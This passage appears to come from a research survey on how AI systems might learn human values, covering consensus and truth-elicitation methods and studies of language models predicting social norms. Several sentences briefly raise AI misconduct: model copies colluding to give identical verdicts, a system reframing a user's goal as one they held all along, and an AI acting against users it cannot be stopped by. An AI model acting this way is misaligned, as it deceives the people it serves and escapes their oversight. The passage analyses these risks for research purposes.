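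The guessing game supports his argument well. If the number is between 1 and 100, watching the principal's earlier behaviour probably won't reveal it, but she can say "37". Assuming she is sincere is also easy to justify in this game, since a lie would make both players lose. People who tell an AI assistant what they want are often in a similar position, so their instructions may be better evidence of their goals than much of what they publish.

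The argument about contracts is weaker, because it assumes that the principal can enforce them. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic model is an idealisation. An AI system that knew exactly what its users wanted could still do something else if they had no way to stop it. LaCroix also argues that alignment requires language, but language makes deception easier too. For example, a grocer can say that old tomatoes are fresh.

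## Formal methods: finding a shared judgement when there is no answer key

Someone who describes a group's values may be lying or mistaken, and an outsider usually has no list of correct answers to check the description against. Anthropologists face this problem when villagers give them conflicting answers about local customs. Researchers in several fields have tried to solve it by comparing people's answers with one another.

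### Working out who knows the rules

Suppose a teacher loses the answer key to a test but still has the pupils' papers. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* explains that she can identify the most knowledgeable pupils by how much they agree with each other and, under certain conditions, recover the key from their answers.

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, worked out the mathematics of this idea, which is now called *cultural consensus theory*. They give each informant a *competence* *D*, the probability that the informant knows the group's answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know the answer guesses at random from *L* possible answers. Two informants can agree because they both know the answer, because one knows it and the other guesses it, or because they both make the same guess. Adding up these probabilities gives

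*P*(agree) = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*.

Suppose a visitor asks Ida and Jonas yes-or-no questions about their town's manners, such as whether people there think it's acceptable to read a postcard addressed to a neighbour. Ida has a competence of 0.8, meaning she knows the answer 80% of the time, and Jonas has a competence of 0.5. They both know the answer 40% of the time, and in the other 60% they agree half the time by chance, so they agree on 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 of the questions. The visitor sees only the 0.7 but can use it to calculate the product of their competences: (2 × 0.7 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.4.

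A product of 0.4 would also fit competences of 1 and 0.4, so the visitor needs a third informant. Petra agrees with Ida on 74% of the questions and with Jonas on 65%, which gives products of 0.48 and 0.30. Ida's competence squared is 0.4 × 0.48/0.30 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8, Jonas's is 0.5 and Petra's is 0.6. With more than three informants, there are more pairs than unknown competences, so researchers look for the values that best fit all the pairs.

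The visitor can now give more weight to the people who know more. For yes-or-no questions, the right weight is ln[(1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*)], which is 2.20 for Ida, 1.39 for Petra and 1.10 for Jonas. If Ida says yes and the other two say no, "no" has the greater total weight, 2.49 to 2.20. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "no" is the town's answer is only 57%.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions for which they had an answer key. They asked 41 students 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions and estimated each student's competence only from how often the students agreed with one another. These estimates correlated at 0.93 with compet
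ences calculated from the key. The method also recovered the right answer to every question except one, which it missed because most of the students wrongly believed that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus. With just four of the students, two strong and two weak, it still recovered 37 of the 40 answers.

When the questions are about customs, the recovered key describes what the town values, and the town may be wrong, as the students were about Spartacus. Agreement can't reveal an error that everybody shares, because each pair of informants would agree exactly as often if every informant reversed every answer.

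The visitor could also treat a language model as an informant and estimate its competence from how often it agrees with the townspeople, which would be a reasonable test of whether it can predict their judgements. But counting five copies of the model as five informants would be a serious mistake, because the theory assumes that informants' errors are independent. If the five copies gave identical answers and the visitor asked nobody else, the formulas would give each copy a competence of 1 and an infinitely weighted vote, whether or not the copies knew anything about the town.

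### One culture or several

The theory also assumes that all the informants share one answer key. If they do, each pair's agreement, corrected for guessing, is the product of their competences. A single positive number per person should then account for the whole table of agreements, apart from chance. Researchers test this with *factor analysis*, which separates a table into patterns, called factors, and measures how much of the variation each accounts for. Romney and colleagues require the first factor to be several times as large as the second, and every informant to have a positive value on the first.

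They applied this test to interviews about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people classified the diseases as contagious or not, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. All 24 agreed, for example, that measles is contagious and arthritis isn't. They also asked which diseases need "hot" or "cold" remedies, a distinction many writers had assumed to be a shared belief in Latin America. Here the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores on the first. They analysed the other 12 separately, in case they belonged to a culture of their own, but again found no single dominant factor. They concluded that these informants had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

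The test detects that sort of general disagreement well, but it can miss disagreement about a few important questions. Suppose a town has two equal-sized groups that share 90% of their rules and give opposite answers on the other 10%, and that everyone has a competence of 0.8 in their own group's rules. The corrected agreement is 0.64 within a group and about 0.51 between groups. Ignoring random variation, the first factor is nine times as large as the second and positive for everyone, so the town passes the test for a single culture.

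If 20 residents then split 11 to 9 on one of the disputed rules, the formulas give about 98% confidence in the majority's answer, because they treat the other nine as bad guessers. This may not matter much in a dispute about postcards, but it would in one about abortion. Romney and colleagues advise against relying heavily on the inferred answer to any particular question. The formal model also requires answers in categories, such as yes and no. *Cultural consensus theory*, a guide to applying the method, describes an informal version that makes fewer assumptions.

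### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Cultural consensus theory assumes that informants are trying to answer correctly. People asked about their own values may instead give the respectable answer, and paying them to agree with the majority would make them more likely to do so. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring rule that can make answering honestly the best strategy even when nobody can check the answers.

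Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. For a respondent who gives answer *k*, the score is

ln(*s*ₖ/*g*ₖ) + α × the sum over all answers *j* of *s*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ).

Here *s* is the share of people who gave an answer, *g* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, *p* is the respondent's own prediction, and α is a positive number that sets the weight of the second part. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part reaches its maximum, zero, when the respondent predicts the shares exactly.

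For example, a survey asks parents whether it is acceptable to read a teenager's diary, and 30% say yes. Those who say yes predict that 35% of parents will say yes, and those who say no predict 16%. The geometric means of all the parents' predictions are about 0.20 for yes and 0.78 for no. A yes answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.4, and a no answer scores ln(0.70/0.78), or about −0.1.

A parent's best bet is to give their real opinion, whether or not it is unusual, because they have to answer before they know the results and their own opinion is evidence of what other people think. Someone who thinks it acceptable to read the diary knows of at least one parent who thinks so, and will usually expect that opinion to be more common than other people do. They should therefore expect the average prediction to underestimate how common it is, and the same reasoning applies to any other opinion.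 Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs about the population. It also assumes that people who share an opinion draw the same conclusion about the population from it, and that people with different opinions draw different conclusions.

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy later used the same idea to find correct answers that most people get wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017) uses the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people think it is, and they expect others to think so too. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes. "No" is therefore more common than people predict, which suggests that the people giving it know something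 the others don't. According to MIT, researchers there have applied the truth serum to artistic judgements, chess and medical diagnoses.

A value judgement can be surprisingly common because people don't realise how many others share it. In the town where everyone privately thinks it wrong to read another person's diary but doesn't know that the neighbours agree, "wrong" would get 100% of the answers and perhaps 50% of the predictions. Its score of ln 2, or 0.69, would usefully show that people had underestimated their consensus, but it would give no reason to think the judgement is correct. Nobody can look up whether it is, as they can look up the capital of Pennsylvania.

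Respondents can also exploit the scoring rule by colluding. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 parents in the diary survey secretly agreed to switch from no to yes. The share saying yes would rise to 40%, while the other parents' predictions stayed the same. If the 100 also left their own predictions unchanged, each would earn about 0.7 for a dishonest yes, whereas an honest no earned −0.1 before the switch.

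### Scoring people by what their answer predicts

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed *peer prediction*, a method in which a rater reports only her own experience and doesn't have to make predictions. A central system uses her report to calculate how likely another rater is to report each possible experience, then scores her on how well that forecast matches the other rater's actual report. With the logarithmic version of the rule, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that report.

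In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product pleases 85% of buyers and a poor one pleases 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience should lower her opinion of the product, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being pleased. If the system paid her simply for agreeing with the next buyer, she would earn more by pretending she liked it. Under peer prediction, her expected scores are as follows, assuming the other rater is honest.

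| Her actual experience | Reports "pleased" | Reports "not pleased" |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Not pleased | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Honest reporting earns the higher score in each row. If a buyer reports "pleased", the system forecasts a 71% chance that the other rater is pleased too, which is too high if the buyer's experience was bad.

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium, though. If all the raters agree to say "pleased" whatever happens, each of them scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is better than anyone can expect from being honest. No single rater gains by breaking the agreement, because reporting "not pleased" would lower her score to ln 0.54, or −0.62. Whoever runs the method must also know in advance how likely each kind of product is and how often each kind pleases people. Prelec's method avoids this requirement by asking respondents for predictions.

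Developers could use such scores to reward people who rate an AI system's answers. The scores might make the raters more honest, but they wouldn't remove a bias the raters share, such as a preference for long answers. A rater who honestly reports being impressed by a long answer correctly predicts that the next rater will be impressed too. If developers trained two copies of a language model on each other's reports, the copies might also collude, since they could score higher by always giving the same verdict than by judging each answer.

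### Conventions as something to learn

All these methods estimate judgements that people already hold, but people often have to settle a question before there is a shared judgement to find. *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), by the cognitive scientist Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, considers how people might do this when there is no correct answer. It starts from a difficulty for utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total happiness. If two flatmates, Lena and Omar, both want the only quiet room, utilitarians need to know who would benefit more. Each can say that the room is worth 10, but nothing establishes that Lena's 10 is the same amount of happiness as Omar's.

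Narens and Skyrms describe how Lena and Omar might still reach a common scale. Each estimates how much is at stake for Lena, measured as the gap between her best and worst outcomes, and divides it by how much is at stake for Omar. Suppose Lena puts this ratio at 2 and Omar puts it at 0.5. At least one of them then multiplies their own figure by a number that moves it closer to the other's, and they repeat this until the figures match. If they settle on a ratio above 1, they agree that more is at stake for Lena, and she gets the room.

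The result depends on who concedes. If Omar makes all the concessions, the ratio ends at 2 and Lena gets the room, but if she makes them all, it ends at 0.5 and he gets it. On Narens and Skyrms's account, the flatmates have reached a convention, like the drivers in Lewis's example, and neither ratio is the true one.

An AI system can learn a convention of this kind by observing what people settle on, and then predict what they will settle on next, without assuming that anyone has the correct comparison. But a system that learned only this would reproduce the advantage stubborn people have in negotiations. It would also learn settlements that ignore everyone outside the negotiation, such as an agreement between Lena and Omar that he can play the drums at night while she is away, made without asking the neighbours.

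One person can have a similar conflict with her past and future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how someone can decide rationally when her values will change. He recommends taking a weighted average of what she valued in the past, values now and will probably value later. A past self deserves more weight if it made sacrifices for its goals, and a future self deserves more if it will share more of her present beliefs and hopes.

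For example, suppose a woman is deciding whether to burn her old diaries. On a common scale, keeping them was worth 6 points more than burning them to her as the girl who wrote them, is worth 4 points less to her now, and will be worth 3 points more to her in old age. With equal weights, the average is (6 − 4 + 3)/3 = 1.7, so she should keep them. If her past, present and future selves get 20%, 70% and 10% of the weight, the average is 1.2 − 2.8 + 0.3 = −1.3, so she should burn them. An AI system could do this calculation easily and might estimate her future values well, but choosing the weights requires another value judgement. The procedure also doesn't exclude bad values, so if she is going to become cruel, her future cruelty gets some weight now.

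### The limit on combining rankings

Pettigrew combines the selves' beliefs and their utilities separately. He avoids combining their rankings of the options directly, partly because of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and asked for four things:

- The rule must give a complete and consistent group ranking whatever rankings people submit.
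- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group must do so too.
- How the group ranks two options must depend only on how people rank those two.
- The rule must not simply copy one person's ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first, as the case of the missing friend's diary can illustrate. Suppose one person ranks privacy first, then safety, then honesty. Another ranks safety first, then honesty, then privacy, and a third ranks honesty first, then privacy, then safety. Two of the three people put privacy above safety, two put safety above honesty, and two put honesty above privacy, so the majority's ranking is circular.

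Each way of avoiding this result has a drawback. The group can leave some options unranked, as Dearnaley's partial ordering does, but then a system gets no guidance on them. It can also consider how strongly people feel, but this requires comparing Lena's 10 with Omar's. Cultural consensus theory avoids the problem by assuming that everyone shares one answer, so it can't help when people really rank the options differently.

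The AI researcher Abram Demski has proposed a procedure that treats no value judgement as final. It uses *quantilizers*, systems that choose at random from, say, the top 10% of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, which makes them less likely to exploit a flaw in the scoring. People first describe several groups of question-answering systems they would trust with a task. Systems drawn from one group then help select the best members of another. The process repeats until another round would change nothing, though people can always run one more.

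Stopping when nothing changes doesn't guarantee that the remaining systems have good values. If the people who set up the scheme liked flattery, they might choose systems that approved of it, and those systems would select others like themselves, so flattery could survive every round.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to combine people's values without first reducing them to rankings of outcomes. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend. Wanting a place where the two of you can talk intimately is closer to a value than wanting one that is open, because it reflects something you care about for its own sake.

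In their process, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond to a particular request. In one request, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. The interview is meant to get past slogans such as "pro-choice" and identify what the person would pay attention to when advising her. The result is a *values card*. One participant's criterion was whether the response encourages the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Another's was whether it helps her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

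Participants then compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. The researchers collect these comparisons in a *moral graph*, in which each link records a situation, two cards and which card participants considered wiser. A system could then prioritize the values that participants think improve on the others.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. They report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and that 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, including those of women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had designated them as experts.

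These results suggest that people who disagree about abortion can accept a common procedure for deciding how to advise someone. They do not establish that the top values are wise, since the graph records only which values participants judged wiser. Those judgements could also form a cycle, as in the diary example. The language model that conducts the interviews may also influence how people describe their values. It is reassuring that participants largely endorsed their cards, although people also endorse flattering descriptions of themselves.

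### Whether plain text is enough

All three developers of the moral graph were also core contributors to *Full-Stack Alignment*, which argues that plain text is an inadequate way to represent values. The paper criticizes the practice of giving a language model principles such as "be helpful" and trusting it to interpret them. It argues that such text doesn't specify how the principles relate to one another, so it can't reliably support reasoning about what to do in a new case.

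For example, a student might ask for the answers to a take-home exam. A system told to be helpful might supply the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning, honesty or the student's right to decide, so the system has to rely on patterns in its training data and may resolve the next case differently. Adding another principle can make the problem worse, because developers can't predict how a system will behave under three principles from how it behaves under two.

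*Full-Stack Alignment* also warns that text mixes values with other things. The phrase "family values" may express someone's concern for children or only show which political side they are on. In a long conversation, a system can suggest a goal, see the user accept it, and then treat it as something the user valued all along.

The paper proposes *thick models of value*, which would represent what a value is about, why someone holds it and how it relates to other values. The moral graph is one of its main examples. Another approach would count a rule as a norm only if a community practises or accepts it. The paper describes such models as "still mostly theoretical" and says few implementations exist.

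The objection is convincing against a short list of principles, but less convincing against learning values from text in general, since people also write down their reasons. The paper exempts law from its criticism because law has precedents and procedures for interpretation, but lawyers learn many of these from text too. Writing can evidently record how principles relate to each other, even if a sentence like "be helpful" does not.

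Developers would still struggle to check whether a model had learned those relationships correctly. A moral graph makes this easier because people can inspect which value ranks above another and in what situation. But the cards are written in ordinary language, and a system still has to work out what it means to encourage someone's own choice when the request is for exam answers. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, so their study doesn't show whether such a model would handle the student's request better than one given a page of plain text.

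## Prediction tests: how closely models match people's judgements

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' predictions with a survey of manners in the United States. The survey combined 37 behaviours, such as singing, arguing and working on a laptop, with 15 situations, such as a bus ride, a job interview and a church, to make 555 scenarios. Some were unusual, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

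In May 2025 the team gave the same scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Their prompt described the scale, told the model to imagine that people from the United States had rated the scenario, and asked it to estimate the average rating to two decimal places. They repeated this five times per scenario and averaged the answers. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average human ratings. The estimates differed from those averages by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any of the 555 participants' own ratings came. In August 2025 the team repeated the test with three newer models.

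| Model | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, rounded | Average error | Average error, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The rounded figures are fairer because participants could answer only in whole numbers. The paper's summary uses the rounded figures for the three newer models but the unrounded figure, 100%, for GPT-4.5. After rounding, two of the 555 participants did better than GPT-4.5.

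GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variation than GPT-4.5 (91%) but had a larger average error. This can happen when a model puts the scenarios in nearly the right order but places many of them too high or too low on the scale.

### Why the models beat nearly everyone

The participants gave their own opinions, whereas the models estimated the average opinion. A woman who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the cinema might give it a 9, even if she knows most people would give it about 5. The comparison counts this as an error of about 4 points, although she is right about what other people think.

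This difference probably explains much of the models' advantage. With about 40 ratings per scenario, the average ratings' median standard error of 0.32 implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.32 × √40, or about 2. If ratings follow a bell curve with that spread, a typical person's rating misses the average by 2 × √(2/π), or about 1.6 points. Someone who knew every average perfectly but gave her own opinion would therefore have more than twice GPT-4.5's error. By the same reasoning, the average of six or seven Americans' own ratings would be about as accurate as GPT-4.5.

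Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate how appropriate a behaviour is are mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is, not their personal preference. This is plausible for belching at a job interview, but less so for praying aloud on a bus, where people may know the norm and dislike it.

A fairer comparison gives people the same task as the models. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a 2026 follow-up by the same group, 320 people estimated the average ratings for the 555 scenarios. Six language models still clearly beat the average person, so their advantage doesn't come only from people and models having had different tasks. Beating the average person is still a weaker result than beating everyone. Many people gave extreme answers, treating behaviour as simply right or wrong, even though the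 researchers had asked them to estimate an average.

### Which scenarios the models got wrong

The largest errors were far too big to come from chance variation among 40 raters. The table shows how far each model was above or below the average human rating in five of the scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong.

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
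| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

Three of the models rated reading in church much too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as something people do privately instead of following the service. The researchers also think films and novels may have made kissing at the cinema seem more acceptable than it is. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but it is probably the most considerate way to talk during a film.

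The team suggests that such errors reflect a limit of learning from text, which would give some support to theories that social understanding requires experience. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-5 was off by only 0.19 points on reading in class, and all three newer models were close on waving to a friend. A model without a body can evidently get these scenarios right. Some of the errors may also come from ambiguous wording. "Read in church" could mean reading the psalm or reading a thriller, and a model that interpreted it as reading a thriller could make an error even if it had learned church etiquette very well.

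However, the models tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between their errors range from 0.29 to 0.60 and average about 0.5. Comparing every model with the same 40 raters would by itself produce a correlation of only about 0.1, given the size of the errors.

Shared errors make consulting several models less useful. If four models have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates shrinks the typical error by about 21%, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. In the 2026 follow-up, averaging the models' estimates helped little, while averaging people's estimates helped a great deal because people made different mistakes. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best.

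### Whether text alone was enough

The models may have seen similar questions in training. The design extends a study that the psychologists Price and Bouffard published in 1974, and a 33-nation survey published in 2011 also asked people to rate everyday behaviours in different situations. But if a model had memorised the survey's results, its rating for reading in class would hardly have been off by nearly 6 points. The models more likely drew on a large amount of text about classrooms, churches and job interviews, which is how learning values from text is supposed to work. For a scenario like the jigsaw puzzle in the lift, a model probably also has to generalise from that text.

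Strimling and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to predict people's judgements through statistical learning from language alone. Their experiment can't show that, because developers had post-trained all four models, and post-training often uses human ratings, which are a form of social feedback. Testing the claim requires base models, which haven't been post-trained.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four base models on two older collections of moral questions. ETHICS has more than 130,000 short scenarios, most of them written by crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Commonsense Norm Bank has about 1.7 million crowd-sourced judgements and was built for Delphi, a system that answered moral questions from the public in 2021. Users soon got Delphi to approve of genocide if it made everybody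 happy, and critics objected that it presented crowd workers' opinions as moral verdicts. The makers described the Norm Bank as a record of what its participants thought, not a standard for how to behave.

Alizadeh and colleagues asked the base models directly whether claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" are true, using a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank items. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did only slightly better than chance, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B got about 75% right. Post-trained versions of the Llama models did about 8 percentage points better than the base models.

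The researchers then used a method called *internal coherence maximization*, which requires no human labels. It starts by labelling a few claims at random, then repeatedly adds or changes labels. It scores a set of labels by how well the model can predict each label from the others, and removes contradictions, such as judging A better than B and B better than A. It usually keeps a change only if the score improves. For example, labelling the claim about quitting "false" should make it easier for the model to predict "true" for "It's rude to leave a job without telling your boss".

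With this method, all four base models matched at least 81% of the human labels in the Norm Bank sample. On everyday moral questions from ETHICS, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 65% to 86%, and the base model Mistral-7B's from 67% to 96%. So the base models had learned a good deal about people's moral judgements from text, but asking them a plain question didn't show it.

Consistency alone couldn't have produced these results, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout a consistent set of labels would often leave it just as consistent. The swapped labels are presumably harder for the model to predict because they don't match how people use words like "polite" and "rude", so that usage helps determine which set is chosen.

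The base models did worst on questions that ETHICS classes as utilitarianism, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B reached only 60%, even with the new method. Such low scores are what one would expect if understanding requires experience, but Llama-3.1-70B reached 82% with no more experience of the situations described than the smaller models had.

These results are also weaker evidence than the American survey of manners. Both collections had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the questions and answers. The Norm Bank also includes material from ETHICS. Each question has two possible answers, so a model can often choose correctly without knowing how strongly people feel. Testing base models on the 555 scenarios would be a more direct test of the claim about text alone, but nobody seems to have done this.

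*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for moral distinctions inside seven base models. In all seven, text about each of five moral themes, such as fairness and loyalty, produced a distinguishable internal pattern. Post-training changed these patterns but didn't create them. The study set a low threshold for calling a pattern distinguishable, a score of 0.55 where chance is 0.5, though many patterns may have scored much higher.

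*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined whether parts of a model that seem to respond to morality respond only to cue words. It also compared base models with their post-trained versions, and found that post-training changed the total strength of the response by between −48% and +20% but had little effect on which parts of the model contributed most. Like the results for base models, this suggests that much of a model's knowledge of moral judgements comes from pretraining.

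### What people do when someone breaks a rule

Knowing that people disapprove of something doesn't tell you what they will do about it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested whether models can predict reactions to bad behaviour. They collected 450 scenarios originally from Reddit, including one in which James wears underwear belonging to his friend and his brother. They asked 871 Americans how James and the people around him would feel, what those people would do, and what they should do. These people could be close friends and family, acquaintances or strangers. The researchers then gave the survey to six post-trained models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

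The human participants expected a lot of restraint. "Do nothing" made up 22% of the reactions they expected from friends and family, 38% from acquaintances and 60% from strangers. The models predicted more condemnation. Three smaller models greatly overestimated how often acquaintances would gossip, in one case by 66%. When the researchers asked what people *should* do, the models shifted from gossip towards confronting the offender, while participants still preferred restraint.

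Predictions were worst for strangers. The researchers reduced the task to whether an observer would punish the offender at all, and scored the models from 0 to 1 for how well they did this without missing cases or raising false alarms. The average score fell to 0.48 for strangers. (The paper gives inconsistent averages for the closer relationships, so the size of the drop is unclear.)

The models' answers also varied less than people's, which is partly to be expected when one model's answers are compared with those of hundreds of people. The models' tendency towards punishment is harder to dismiss, although they were compared only with what people *expected* others to do. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how often others will enforce a norm. If that happened here, the models were even further from how people really behave.

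The bias could come from the training text. People are more likely to post online about confronting a man who pushed into a queue than about sighing and saying nothing, so a model trained on those posts would learn that people often confront queue-jumpers. But developers may also have rewarded clear condemnation during post-training, and Rai and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations because they tested no base models. They also used only one wording of their prompt.

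In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested models on the norms involved in cleaning, tidying and serving. Even the strongest models were inconsistent at identifying and applying the relevant norm, especially when it was implicit or conflicted with another. This task is closer to extending values than to prediction, and its conflicts between norms resemble the one between privacy and safety in the case of the missing friend's diary.

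### Whether the wording changes the answer

If a model's verdict depends on how someone phrases the question, a single score may be weak evidence of what the model has learned. In *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, Shi and Scherrer (2024) describe an early test of this, which they ran on 28 models in May 2023. The models had to choose between two actions in each of about 1,400 scenarios. In half, one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of running her over. In the other half, neither action was clearly better, as when a dying mother asks for help to end her life.

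The researchers asked each question in three ways, with the actions in both orders, for a total of six versions. A model that always picks the first action will look decisive on any single version but will contradict itself when the order is reversed.

Most models chose the better action in the clear cases and split their answers fairly evenly in the unclear ones. Sport was an exception, with 11 of the 28 models choosing to have a basketball player pretend that an opponent had fouled him. Shi and Scherrer suspect that people often describe this sort of cheating in the training text, which would fit with pretraining, since it rewards models for matching what people write.

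Four large commercial models had strong preferences even in the unclear cases. These preferences were similar across the four models and held when the questions were reworded. Shi and Scherrer suggest that post-training on people's ratings may have produced them. A stable answer therefore doesn't show that a model has found a human consensus, since there may not be one. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but asking each question in several ways is still good practice.

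Some later results hold up well when the prompt changes. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found that four models underestimated the differences between 90 societies. For 30 scenarios, they also tried two other prompts. One asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was, instead of asking for people's average rating, and the other used a scale from 0 to 100. Every model underestimated the differences with every version, so this error is unlikely to come from a quirk of one prompt.

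Other changes of wording change the question itself. Alizadeh and colleagues gave models 8,094 statements that a particular group of people has a right set out in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted rejecting a statement as an error, and base models made this error about 12% of the time. All the models made fewer errors when the statements used "should have" instead of "have".

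The researchers treat the errors as social bias, and some of them probably are. But "have the right" can also be a claim about current law, which in some countries denies people that right. A model that rejects "have the right" and accepts "should have the right" may be correctly distinguishing a claim about the law from a value judgement.

In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models likewise gave different answers about what people should do and what they would do. The gap depended on the model's size and post-training. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question can't show whether a model has misjudged people's values or their behaviour.

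Multiple-choice questions also remove much of the difficulty of giving moral advice, because they supply the options. Aarhus University's *Naturalistic Measure of Social Norms Alignment* (2026) proposes letting people and models answer social dilemmas in their own words, then measuring how closely their solutions match. Someone still has to decide when two solutions count as the same. For example, "tell her gently" and "tell her the truth" might match or differ, depending on which part of the advice that person cares about.

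### How answer keys hide disagreement

ETHICS shows how much a score can depend on the choice of questions. It kept a scenario only if enough raters agreed on it, for example four out of five, and discarded the rest as ambiguous. This is sensible for testing whether a model knows that feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat is wrong, but it makes a high score weak evidence of how the model would do on questions that people disagree about.

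The filter doesn't remove every disputed question either. If 60% of people think an action is wrong and 40% think it is fine, there is a 42% chance that at least four of five random raters will agree. In about a fifth of those cases, they will agree on the minority's view, and a model that correctly predicted the majority's view would lose a mark.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) makes a similar criticism of an earlier study, which had concluded that language models were better than people at recognising moral content in text. That study used a strict majority vote as its answer key, which left mostly the less ambiguous cases. *Beyond Human Judgment* uses a statistical model that takes the annotators' disagreement into account. For predicting values, this seems clearly better than a single correct answer, because a 60–40 split over whether parents may read their teenager's diary is itself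 a fact about people's values.

### Finding values in single sentences

Some researchers give models the different task of identifying the values that a text expresses. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) used about 74,000 English sentences from news articles and political manifestos, many of them machine-translated. Annotators had marked which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 values each sentence expressed. These values include personal and societal security, humility, hedonism and concern for others.

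Yeste and Rosso first trained a classifier to decide whether a sentence expressed any value. They measured it with an *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged sentences that really expressed a value with the share of value-expressing sentences that were flagged. The classifier scored about 0.73, where 1 is perfect. A program that flagged every sentence would do almost as well, scoring about 0.67, because roughly half the sentences expressed a value.

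Identifying the specific value was much harder. The best combination of classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.332 across the 19 values. This average counts every value equally, so rare ones like humility and hedonism pull it down. A classifier normally assigns a value when it estimates a probability above 0.5, which makes it miss most rare values. Choosing a better cut-off helped as much as anything else the researchers tried, raising a standard classifier's score from 0.282 to 0.315.

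Language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did worse than the specially trained classifiers. Yeste and Rosso used only models that could run on one consumer graphics card, so their result is weak evidence about the much larger models that predicted American manners.

The low scores are consistent with those predictions. A model can predict that people object to reading diaries without predicting whether a researcher would classify the objection as security or respect for rules. A single sentence also often provides too little context. "The committee will publish its accounts every year" might express a commitment to honesty or just a legal requirement, and to decide, readers would need the surrounding paragraphs, which a language model's pretraining text includes.

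### Court rulings as an answer key

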